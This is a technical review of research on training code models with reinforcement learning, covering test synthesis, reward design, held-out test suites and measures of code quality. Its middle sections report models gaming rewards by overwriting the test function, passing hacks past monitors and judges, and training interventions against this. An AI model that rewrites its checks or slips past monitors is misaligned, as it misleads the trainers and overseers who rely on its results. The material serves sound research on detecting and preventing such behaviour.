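A model that sees only the task description tends to write tests for ordinary cases. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, also show it wrong programs to break. For each problem:

1. A language model writes many faulty solutions. The trainer runs them on the existing tests and keeps those that pass some tests but not all. If several pass and fail exactly the same tests, only one stays.
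2. The model receives these programs in batches and writes tests that at least one of them should fail.
3. A checking program removes inputs that break the problem's rules.
4. A known correct solution, the reference, computes the expected output for each remaining input. A test stays only if at least one faulty program fails it.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch, and the trainer picks some from each group, so that the suite covers many kinds of mistake.

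The researchers trained Qwen3-32B by GRPO on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, with about 40 tests per problem. With a binary reward, the model scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench when trained with the CodeContests+ tests and 67.8% when trained with the new ones. Choosing a more varied 40 from the existing tests alone gave 66.9%. The LiveCodeBench period they used has at most 279 problems, so the 2.4-point gain is at most seven problems. The score on a set of Codeforces problems also rose, from 35.6 to 38.5.

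Step 1 has a weakness in that it keeps only programs that the existing tests already reject. The one-line `remove_Occ` passes all three of its tests, so the pipeline would treat it as correct and discard it. A new test might still catch it, since a test written against one fault often exposes others, but the method doesn't target false positives directly.

### Training a test writer against a coder

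Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, don't need to know in advance which programs are wrong. Their method, UTRL, uses two copies of Qwen3-4B, one to write code and one to write tests, and 15,249 problems with a reference solution each:

1. The coder writes several solutions to a problem, and the test writer writes a set of tests.
2. The trainer discards every test that the reference solution fails.
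3. The test writer earns a reward for catching the coder's solutions and for writing valid tests:

$$r = \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{solutions that fail a valid test}}{\text{all sampled solutions}} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\text{valid tests}}{\max(\text{tests written}, \tau)}$$

4. The trainer then stops updating the test writer and trains the coder, whose reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.
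5. The cycle starts again with the improved coder.

The weight λ balances the two aims. The minimum τ prevents the test writer from earning full marks for validity with a single trivial test.

After the coder's first round of training, the average share of its solutions that the tests caught fell from 0.626 to 0.375. The test writer's second round raised it to 0.447, and a third brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues then compared coders trained in different ways on 945 TACO problems:

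| Training of the coder | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's own tests | 15.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with UTRL's tests | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with tests written by GPT-4o | under 12% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.6% |

UTRL's coder came within about six problems of the one trained on the dataset's tests. But the scores also came from TACO's tests, which have known gaps on hard problems. Passing these tests about equally often may not mean that the two coders are correct equally often.

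UTRL's reward also never checks whether a caught program is wrong. If a problem has several right answers and the coder's program gives a different one from the reference, it still counts as caught. The test writer could learn to seek out inputs with many right answers. A trainer should remove such problems before training or add programs that can check any valid output.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that partly guards against this. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes the dataset's tests. A generated test that accepts all the correct programs earns a point for every wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. CURE doesn't require a reference solution,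 but it inherits the gaps in the dataset's tests. If a wrong program passes those tests, it counts as correct, and a new test that exposes it earns nothing or loses points.

CURE provides some evidence that generated tests make a good reward. When its trained test writer supplied the reward for a 14-billion-parameter coder over 150 steps, the coder improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. CURE's two main models also gained an average of 5.3 percentage points in pass@1, but that isn't evidence for generated tests because the coder's reward in those runs came from the dataset's tests.

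Xu and colleagues' two-stage method also trains one model to write both programs and tests. Stage 1 rewards any test whose expected output matches the reference solution's output, unless the test copies an example from the task. Stage 2 shows the model one of its own recent wrong programs and rewards only a test that the reference passes and that program fails. Starting directly with stage 2 gave almost no reward for many steps, because a weak model rarely writes a test that meets both conditions. The researchers therefore switched stages when about 75% of the tests were valid, which took 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

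The coder's reward again comes only from the dataset's tests. The 1.5B model scored 20.6% on LiveCodeBench after training on both coding and test writing, against 18.5% after the same number of steps on coding alone. On TACO the scores were 12.3% and 11.2%. Training only on test writing also raised the model's coding score on TACO, from 5.6% to 7.9%. Learning to find faults may help a model avoid them, although the LiveCodeBench difference is only about six problems. A full training run took about 720 GPU hours for the smaller model and 960 for the larger.

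### When the new tests are wrong

A test writer that has to supply the expected output faces a trade-off, which Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, measured. Their model receives a faulty program and writes a test to break it. They first compared two ways of rewarding it:

| Reward | Inputs that can expose the fault | Correct expected outputs | Valid tests that catch the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
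| Separate rewards for a fault-finding input and a correct output | 62.6% | 44.7% | 30.1% |
| Reward only for a valid test that catches the fault | 47.5% | 67.7% | 29.7% |

Inputs that break programs tend to be unusual, and their correct outputs are the hardest to work out. Changing the reward shifted the model's balance between finding such inputs and getting their outputs right, but did not produce more usable tests.

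The full ATGEN method trains a test-writing model on programs whose faults get harder to catch as the model improves. Once the model can write a test that a faulty program fails, the trainer replaces that program with a newly sampled one that passes the latest test but fails the dataset's tests. After this training, 37.0% of a 7-billion-parameter model's tests were valid and caught the fault, compared with 23.4% of GPT-4-turbo's. A smaller coding model also learned more from ATGEN's tests than from those of two weaker test writers.

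About a quarter of the ATGEN model's expected outputs were still wrong. If such errors are independent, a suite of ten tests has only a 5% chance of containing none. Under a binary reward, the other 95% of suites would reject almost every correct program. A pass-rate reward is less affected by a few bad tests, but it has the problems described earlier. If a reference solution is available, the trainer can avoid this trade-off by letting the model choose only the test inputs and using the reference to compute the expected outputs, as Zhang and colleagues do.

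The input checker removed about 30% of their generated tests, but a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid and made correct programs fail. If these were spread evenly, more than 98% of suites with 40 tests would contain at least one invalid test. Since the binary reward still worked, the invalid tests are probably concentrated in a minority of problems. The filtering rule that Chambon and colleagues published in July 2026 could remove many of these problems, because it drops any problem where new tests reject too many known correct solutions.

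Zhang and colleagues instead gave partial credit. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and the rest earn a tenth of their pass rate. This raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 68.4%, and from 66.0% to 67.2% when they left out the input checker. The partial rewards are small, but GRPO's normalisation largely restores them to full strength in groups where no program passes every test, so the problems with pass-rate rewards remain.

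### Whether a teacher's tests limit the student

A trainer without good tests might have the teacher write them. Suppose the teacher misreads the `remove_Occ` task as removing every occurrence of the character. If the teacher also supplies the expected outputs, its test for "hellolloll" will require "heoo" and reject every correct program.

If a reference solution supplies the outputs, the teacher can help expose a mistake it makes itself. It only has to propose a string in which the character appears at least three times, and it could do so by accident, since a random six-letter string of a's and b's contains three or more a's 66% of the time.

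CURE (Wang et al.) argues that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem, while ATGEN (Li et al.) argues that it takes comparable reasoning because the model has to predict the output. Both can be right. A model can often work out the output for a small input by hand, but it needs a working solution to compute the output for an input too large for a slow algorithm.

Some test inputs also take insight to find, such as the chain-shaped tree that exposes a slow program in He and colleagues' example. A teacher that hasn't thought of a mistake will probably not test for it, and the student can then learn it without losing reward. Showing the teacher the student's programs makes such mistakes easier to spot.

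The closest experimental evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' comparison, in which tests from GPT-4o trained the coder less well than tests from a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained against that coder. However, GPT-4o wasn't the coder's teacher, and its tests may have done worse because they had wrong expected outputs rather than because they missed cases.

A model's general ability doesn't seem to be the main limit on how well it writes tests. The small test writer ranked programs much like the dataset's tests did, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4.1, but it still missed many mistakes. When its tests were used to pick the best of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B, 14.9% of the chosen programs passed the dataset's tests, compared with 20.3% when the dataset's own tests were used.

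### Keeping the tests out of reach

If the student can't see the tests, it can't copy their values, but it may still be able to change how they run. In *Steering RL training*, the student's code and the test function ran in the same program, so the student could replace the function with its own. The researchers consider this setup an easy mistake to make. Trainers can prevent the replacement by running the student's program in a separate process and checking its output from outside.

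Software projects have more places where an answer can leak. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, notes that building a project with its developers' fix applied can leave behind files that reveal the fix. The MiMo team removed such leaks and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions, but still reports many exploit paths that it had not observed during training and that its clean-up did not cover. A trainer therefore has to keep reading samples of what the student did, even when the environment appears to have no leaks.

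*ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests has a drawback, because the model can't use them to see why its program failed. A compromise is to show the student a few tests as examples and base the reward on others. Neither approach makes the tests more complete, so a program still passes if no test catches its mistake.

### A second suite that never gives reward

To find out whether such mistakes are spreading, a trainer can reserve a second test suite and run it only on programs that have already earned the reward. The useful number is

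$$\text{unconfirmed share} = \frac{\text{rewarded programs that fail the reserved suite}}{\text{all rewarded programs}}$$

The gap between the two pass rates can mislead. Suppose that early in training 20% of rollouts pass the reward suite and 18% pass both suites, and that later the figures are 60% and 54%. The gap has tripled from two points to six because the student passes more often, but the unconfirmed share is still 10%. If instead only 45% pass both suites later, the unconfirmed share has risen to 25%, and the student has probably begun to overfit.

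Even if the share stays constant, false positives may have been present from the start, as in the MBPP experiment. A trainer should therefore also measure the share before reinforcement learning. Overly strict reserved tests raise the share too, so the trainer should read some of the programs that fail them.

The second suite should come from a different source, as in Smith and colleagues' study of program repair. If a trainer splits one test generator's output at random, both halves will lack any kind of input that the generator never produces.

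Reserving tests weakens the reward if there are few to begin with. Running the reserved tests takes little extra compute, since only rewarded programs need checking and a sample of them is enough. Keeping these tests out of training decisions is harder. If the trainer uses them to choose the final checkpoint or decide which rollouts to keep, training also starts to favor wrong programs that the reserved tests miss. A reserved test that exposes a common mistake may be worth moving into the reward suite, but the trainer then needs a new one to replace it.

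### Penalties, screening and altered instructions

*Steering RL training*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, compares ways of changing the training itself. The student, Qwen3-4B, trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. The prompt named the test function but didn't mention that the student could replace it. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed the student's own version of the function but failed the full set of tests.

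Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked on 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, they wrote a correct program but replaced the function anyway.

The researchers tried two responses to a rollout that a monitor flags as a hack. A *penalty* subtracts an amount equal to the reward for a correct program. *Screening* leaves the rollout out of the update. They ran each combination of response and monitor three times:

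- **A perfect monitor** kept hacking near 0% with penalties and at 0.9% with screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.
- **A monitor with 10% of its labels flipped** let one of three penalty runs learn the hack, for an average rate of 15%.
- **A probe**, a simple classifier that reads the student's internal activations, prevented hacking in all three penalty runs, though it was only about 80% accurate. One screening run still learned to hack.
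- **A language model judge** was about 50% accurate during training but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, while two of three screening runs learned to hack. Both responses left the student noticeably worse at coding.

A penalty can be too small to make hacking worse than failing honestly. Suppose an undetected hack gets a reward of 1 and a failed honest attempt gets 0. If the monitor catches a share c of hacks and subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each one, the average reward for a hack is 1 − cλ. That is more than the reward for failing unless λ is at least 1/c. In the run that failed, c was 90% and λ was 1, so a hack would still average 0.1.

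Raising λ to 1.5 brings the average down to −0.35. But if the monitor also flags 10% of correct programs, the increase lowers their average reward from 0.9 to 0.85, and each flagged one now scores below an honest failure. An inaccurate monitor therefore requires a strong penalty, which also falls on the correct programs it flags by mistake.

Screening only removes the examples that the monitor catches, so it never pushes the student away from the hack. At the same monitor accuracy, it reduced coding performance by about 2.3 points less than the penalty did. But when the monitor flagged more than half the rollouts, few were left in each update, and the hacks it missed had a large influence. Four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

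A student can also learn to get past the monitor. In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last steps. In one of them, the answers became much longer, and the judge was less reliable on long answers. The researchers consider the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because there were few runs.

The last method was *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that permits the student to exploit the tests, then removes it. This is meant to make the student associate the hack with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. The results varied widely between runs. The prompt that explicitly described the loophole gave the best protection but reduced coding performance the most.

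Khalifa and colleagues later compared similar methods on their number puzzles and got more encouraging results. Penalties, inoculation prompting, instructions forbidding changes to the test, and removing the teacher's hacks from the imitation data all brought hacking below 20%. Larger penalties worked better than small ones, as the calculation above suggests. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed, but the student solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Only the penalties and the clean imitation data preserved honest performance.

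*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) adjusts each rollout's advantage instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, and compares this with a penalty from a language model judge. In an environment without a loophole, none of the interventions measurably reduced pass@1. That is reassuring for a trainer who doesn't know whether a loophole exists, but the judge in *Steering RL training* hurt coding performance in an environment that had one.

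These training changes do little about honest overfitting, which a monitor for cheating won't flag. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that every method they compared needs some information about the true result or about whether the student hacked. A trainer with incomplete tests can only approximate either. The reserved suite could supply an approximation, but once its results affect the reward, it is no longer an independent check.

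## Measuring code quality that tests do not see

Tests check only what a program does when it runs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a Python function with an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and data resampling that the task didn't ask for. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both pass the task's five tests.

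A reviewer would prefer the short repair, but "quality" is too broad to measure as one thing. It is easier to measure in parts:

| Part of code quality | A way to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on untested cases | New tests on which the patch and a reference fix give different results | A difference isn't always an error |
| Damage to other code | The project's full set of tests, then fixes and reverts after merging | Tests have gaps, and people may not notice later damage |
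| Size and precision of the change | How much more code the patch changes than the smallest known fix | Someone has to know the smallest fix |
| Readability and maintainability | Reviewers' decisions, or counts of complexity and duplication | Reviewers disagree, and a count can fall without the code getting clearer |
| Security | Simulated attacks and automatic scans of the code | Attacks cover only the flaws someone expected, and scans raise false alarms |

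### Untested cases and damage elsewhere

Like the earlier SWE-bench audits, *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured behaviour on untested cases by adding new tests that the developers' fix passes. These tests rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, although, as in the earlier audits, some of the rejected patches may be valid alternatives to the developers' fix.

Language models are also poor at writing tests that separate correct patches from incorrect ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, the best system wrote tests that reproduced the reported problem on 59.29% of tasks, but its tests also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21% of tasks.

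Damage to other code sometimes appears only after a project has merged the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) had more favourable results after following 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents did not differ measurably from humans. Both findings can be true because a fix may repair only one line of a change, whereas a revert undoes all of it.

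Merged code is a selected sample, though, because a person has accepted it and may have corrected it first. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. Reviewers also miss things. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) wrote tests for the changed lines in 30 merged performance fixes and found that 14 of the fixes changed behaviour in a way the description did not mention.

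### How much code a repair changes

To measure unnecessary changes, Zhu and colleagues started with correct solutions to 400 short Python problems and put one or two small faults into each. The smallest repair is then known, because it just reverses the faults. If C is the faulty program, G the original and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where d is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer program. In a 100-token function with one wrong token, a repair that replaces 21 tokens has an excess of 0.20.

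GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, repaired 82.3% of the programs. Its average excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. When the prompt also asked it to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 0.159. Across all the models and settings, this request lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised pass@1 by 2.3 points. Much of over-editing is therefore default behavior that an instruction can change, and comparisons between models depend on the prompt.

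The measure matches human judgement well. Three developers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing their source. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. But when the researchers checked repairs with a large excess, about 18% of those they could classify were valid alternative fixes. The measure also doesn't suit new features or redesigns, which have no smallest correct change to compare against.

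### METR's maintainer study

A project's maintainers, the developers who review contributions, decide whether a patch is good enough to merge. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The 296 AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests rejected good work.

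The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because it had not asked the agents to write any. It also removed leftover debugging files, and both choices favoured the models.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

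On average, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score after this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. They would therefore have merged about 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the reviews.

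The baseline of 32 approvals out of 47 is uncertain. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from 15 to 29 points. METR's intervals do not account for this uncertainty. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so some of that difference may reflect one person's standards.

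The result also doesn't depend on small matters of taste. METR had the maintainers rate how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way there, but the models' scores on this easier standard were still only about half their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

The maintainers gave three main reasons: the patch did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are errors that the tests missed, so the gap is not only about style.

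The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. Acceptance barely rose with Claude Opus 4, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

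METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

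GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. SWE-bench records task lengths only in broad ranges, so the exact minutes are unreliable, but the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality are consistent with this drop.

### What the study can't establish

Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their patches. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers also didn't have the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline.

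METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In its check, the tests rejected a valid patch on one of 27 issues. That sample is too small to rule out the larger share of overly strict tests that OpenAI found in the same benchmark. If maintainers would have accepted many of the failed patches, the gap is smaller than METR estimates.

Acceptance also seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores. So the study gives little reason to think that the gap is widening. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel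 Becker expects rapid progress to close even two- to tenfold gaps quickly.

### Mergeability of patches by 2026 models

The closest thing to a follow-up on newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, whereas METR's judged finished patches. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. The grader runs hidden tests and limits which files and how many lines a patch may change. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and uses a language model to judge style and design.

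One task asks for a function that prints warnings, to be used wherever the program issues one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if someone later sends warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. No test of current behaviour could detect this flaw, but the maintainer treats it as a reason to reject the patch.

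A patch that breaks any essential rule scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted share of the remaining points. On the 50 hardest tasks of the June 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more essential rules. From version 1.1 to 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Kimi K3 falls much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%.

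These scores show that the 2026 models still often fall short of maintainers' standards, but they don't measure how large METR's gap would be today. A zero can mean a bug or a design fault, and the published scores don't separate the two. Cognition sells a coding agent, and outsiders can't check its rules because it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

### Maintainability over repeated changes

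A reviewer sees one patch at a time, but poor structure mostly adds work later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, split into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, and later adds searches by code structure. The agent never sees the tests, and at each stage it gets only the new request and its existing code.

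They measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f has a mass

$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\mathrm{lines}(f)}$$

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the code. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 12 and three 25-line functions with a CC of 4 each. The masses are 120 and three times 20, so erosion is 120/180, or 67%. Cutting the large function in two at an arbitrary point could bring erosion to zero without making the program any easier to read.

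None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8% of the stages. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent added nearly identical branches for each new option.

Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. This comparison probably favours the human projects, since the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wordy code they had seen agents write. Comparing changes over time is fairer, and erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects.

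It is less clear whether erosion causes later failures. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later requests may be harder. An instruction to avoid wordy and over-engineered code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main cause of failure, that share should have risen. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains agent changes across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. EvoClaw scores only whether the code works, so it can't show whether erosion caused the drop.

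### Security flaws in code that works

An exploit test attacks a finished program with a prepared malicious input. Like any test, it can reveal a flaw but can't show that there are none, so *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) treats the results as an upper bound on security. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) adds static analysis, which looks for risky patterns without running the code. The benchmark labels a working patch suspicious rather than vulnerable if the patch avoids the flaw the task was built around but the analysis reports a new risk.

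Many working programs fail such checks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on real-world tasks and found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the solutions that worked. Security benchmarks tend to use tasks where a flaw is likely, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

The flaws are often easy to overlook. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified about 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its checks but was insecure. In 41 of them the agent had added a new vulnerability, and in ten it had written a password, key or similar secret directly into code that otherwise often worked correctly. In most of the others, the agent had left out a protection or implemented it inadequately. These counts don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

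An exploit test can also be a weak target. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gave three Claude models 112 known vulnerabilities to repair. It checked each repair against the original attack and against the test the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

| Model | Stops the original attack | Stops the attack but fails the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
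| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 29.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the attack in about 101 cases, but about 33 of those repairs failed the developers' test. Some may be sound repairs that failed only because the test is too narrow, while others may block one malicious input and leave the underlying weakness in place. Someone has to read the 33 repairs to count each kind.

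### Whether the ranking of models changes

A model that passes more tests usually writes more patches that a maintainer would accept, because more of its patches work. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures. But a model's test score is a poor predictor of the quality of the patches that pass.

Across 15 models in the *SlopCodeBench* results, the rank correlation between the share of stages a model solves, ignoring tests from earlier stages, and how little its code erodes is only about 0.20. The correlation with low verbosity is about 0.14, where 1 would mean that the rankings match exactly. The positive correlation for erosion depends on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which do well on both stages solved and erosion. Without them, it is about −0.23. With so few models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

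A developer's newer models don't reliably write cleaner patches than its older ones either. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with V3.2, on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108, while V3.2 solved 133 and R1 solved 79. On the tasks that both models in a pair solved (71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek), two static analysis tools showed no significant difference in quality. Most patches scored the same on one of the tools, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Tasks that both models can solve are also likely to be the easier ones, which leave less room for bad code.

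Different measures of quality can also rank the same models differently. When repairing small faults, GPT-5.5 did more than four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7, which makes its patches harder to review. But when the two models extended their own programs in *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-5.5's code had less erosion (0.49 against 0.76) and less verbosity (0.32 against 0.48). The rankings differ because the first result measures how well a model preserves existing code, while the second measures the structure of code it wrote itself.

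## Rewarding code quality, and comparing student with teacher

A distilled student could in principle write better code than its teacher, but no published study appears to have shown this. Training on a test reward alone can't target code quality, because every program that passes gets the same reward. The trainer needs another reward that ranks passing programs by quality, and does so correctly often enough to help.

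### Why a student could write better code

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ and a signal that ranks them, but not a perfect program to copy. Suppose half of a student's programs are good, meaning they would satisfy a reviewer, and a grader shown one good and one bad program picks the good one 70% of the time. If the student writes two programs, both are good 25% of the time and exactly one is good 50% of the time, so the grader's pick is good 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% of the time. If training brings the student to the level of the picked programs, a second round raises the share of good programs to about 70% and a third to 78%.

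The grader never writes a program in this process, so its coding skill doesn't limit the student's. A teacher could train a student to write better code than the teacher does, as long as judging code is easier than writing it. This seems plausible for some qualities of code. For example, a reader can see that a 240-line function full of near-identical branches is badly organised without knowing how to reorganise it.

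*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports a lift of this kind in a model trained on those of its own projects that passed an executable check. Before this training, the model produced no passing projects in 32 attempts on four of 25 held-out tasks. With 512 attempts at each of those four tasks, it produced between 3 and 23 passing projects per task. After the training, it produced between 6 and 25 per task in 32 attempts. The original model would need 25 to 35 attempts to have the same chance of success as the trained model has in one.

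The training made the model's rare successes common without extending what it could do. That might be enough for code quality, because a developer usually sees one patch. A student that reliably writes its best code would look better than a teacher that writes equally good code one time in five.

Models that solve more problems also tend to write cleaner code. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared single attempts by thirteen current models. Those that passed more contest problems had fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96) and higher ratings from a model judge (0.90). But these models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so a student that outperforms its teacher because of a test reward may not follow the same pattern.

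### Why it might not

Imitation passes on the teacher's habits along with its knowledge. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, the student that inherited all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's action types also relied more heavily on a few of them (its entropy was 0.41 bits lower). The study looked at how the agents worked, not at the code they wrote, but habits of naming, commenting and structuring code probably carry over too. A test reward changes such habits only if they affect whether programs pass.

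Using the teacher as a grader may not help with these habits, because a teacher that writes a certain kind of bad code is likely to rate it highly, making its errors systematic. For example, the 70% grader might rank programs correctly on 70% of tasks and always rank the worse program higher on the other 30%, perhaps because it counts needless input checks as good practice.

| Rounds of selection | Good programs, random grading errors | Good programs, errors always on the same tasks |
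|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Many | nearly 100% | 70% |

After one round, the blind spot is not visible in the average. By the end, the student writes almost no good programs on the affected tasks, although half of its programs on them were good at the start. It could still surpass the teacher overall if the teacher writes good code on fewer than 70% of tasks. The teacher's ability to recognise good code limits the student, and that ability may be higher or lower than the teacher's ability to write it.

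### Rewards from static analysis

Static analysis is the cheapest quality signal, since a program can check every rollout for risky or untidy patterns without running it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined it with unit tests in the reward

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

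where r_quality is 1 if the analysis finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, r_function is the share of tests passed, and α sets the balance. A program that does not run earns −1. One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, asks for database queries. Its detector traces whether text typed by a user can reach the database without being made safe, which would let an attacker insert commands. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 85 test tasks:

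| Reward | Passes the tests | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The test reward taught the model to write queries that worked but were almost always insecure. Pasting the user's text straight into the query is probably the easiest way to get the right output, and no test penalized it. So training with this reward can make a student's habits worse than they were after imitation if the tests don't check for them.

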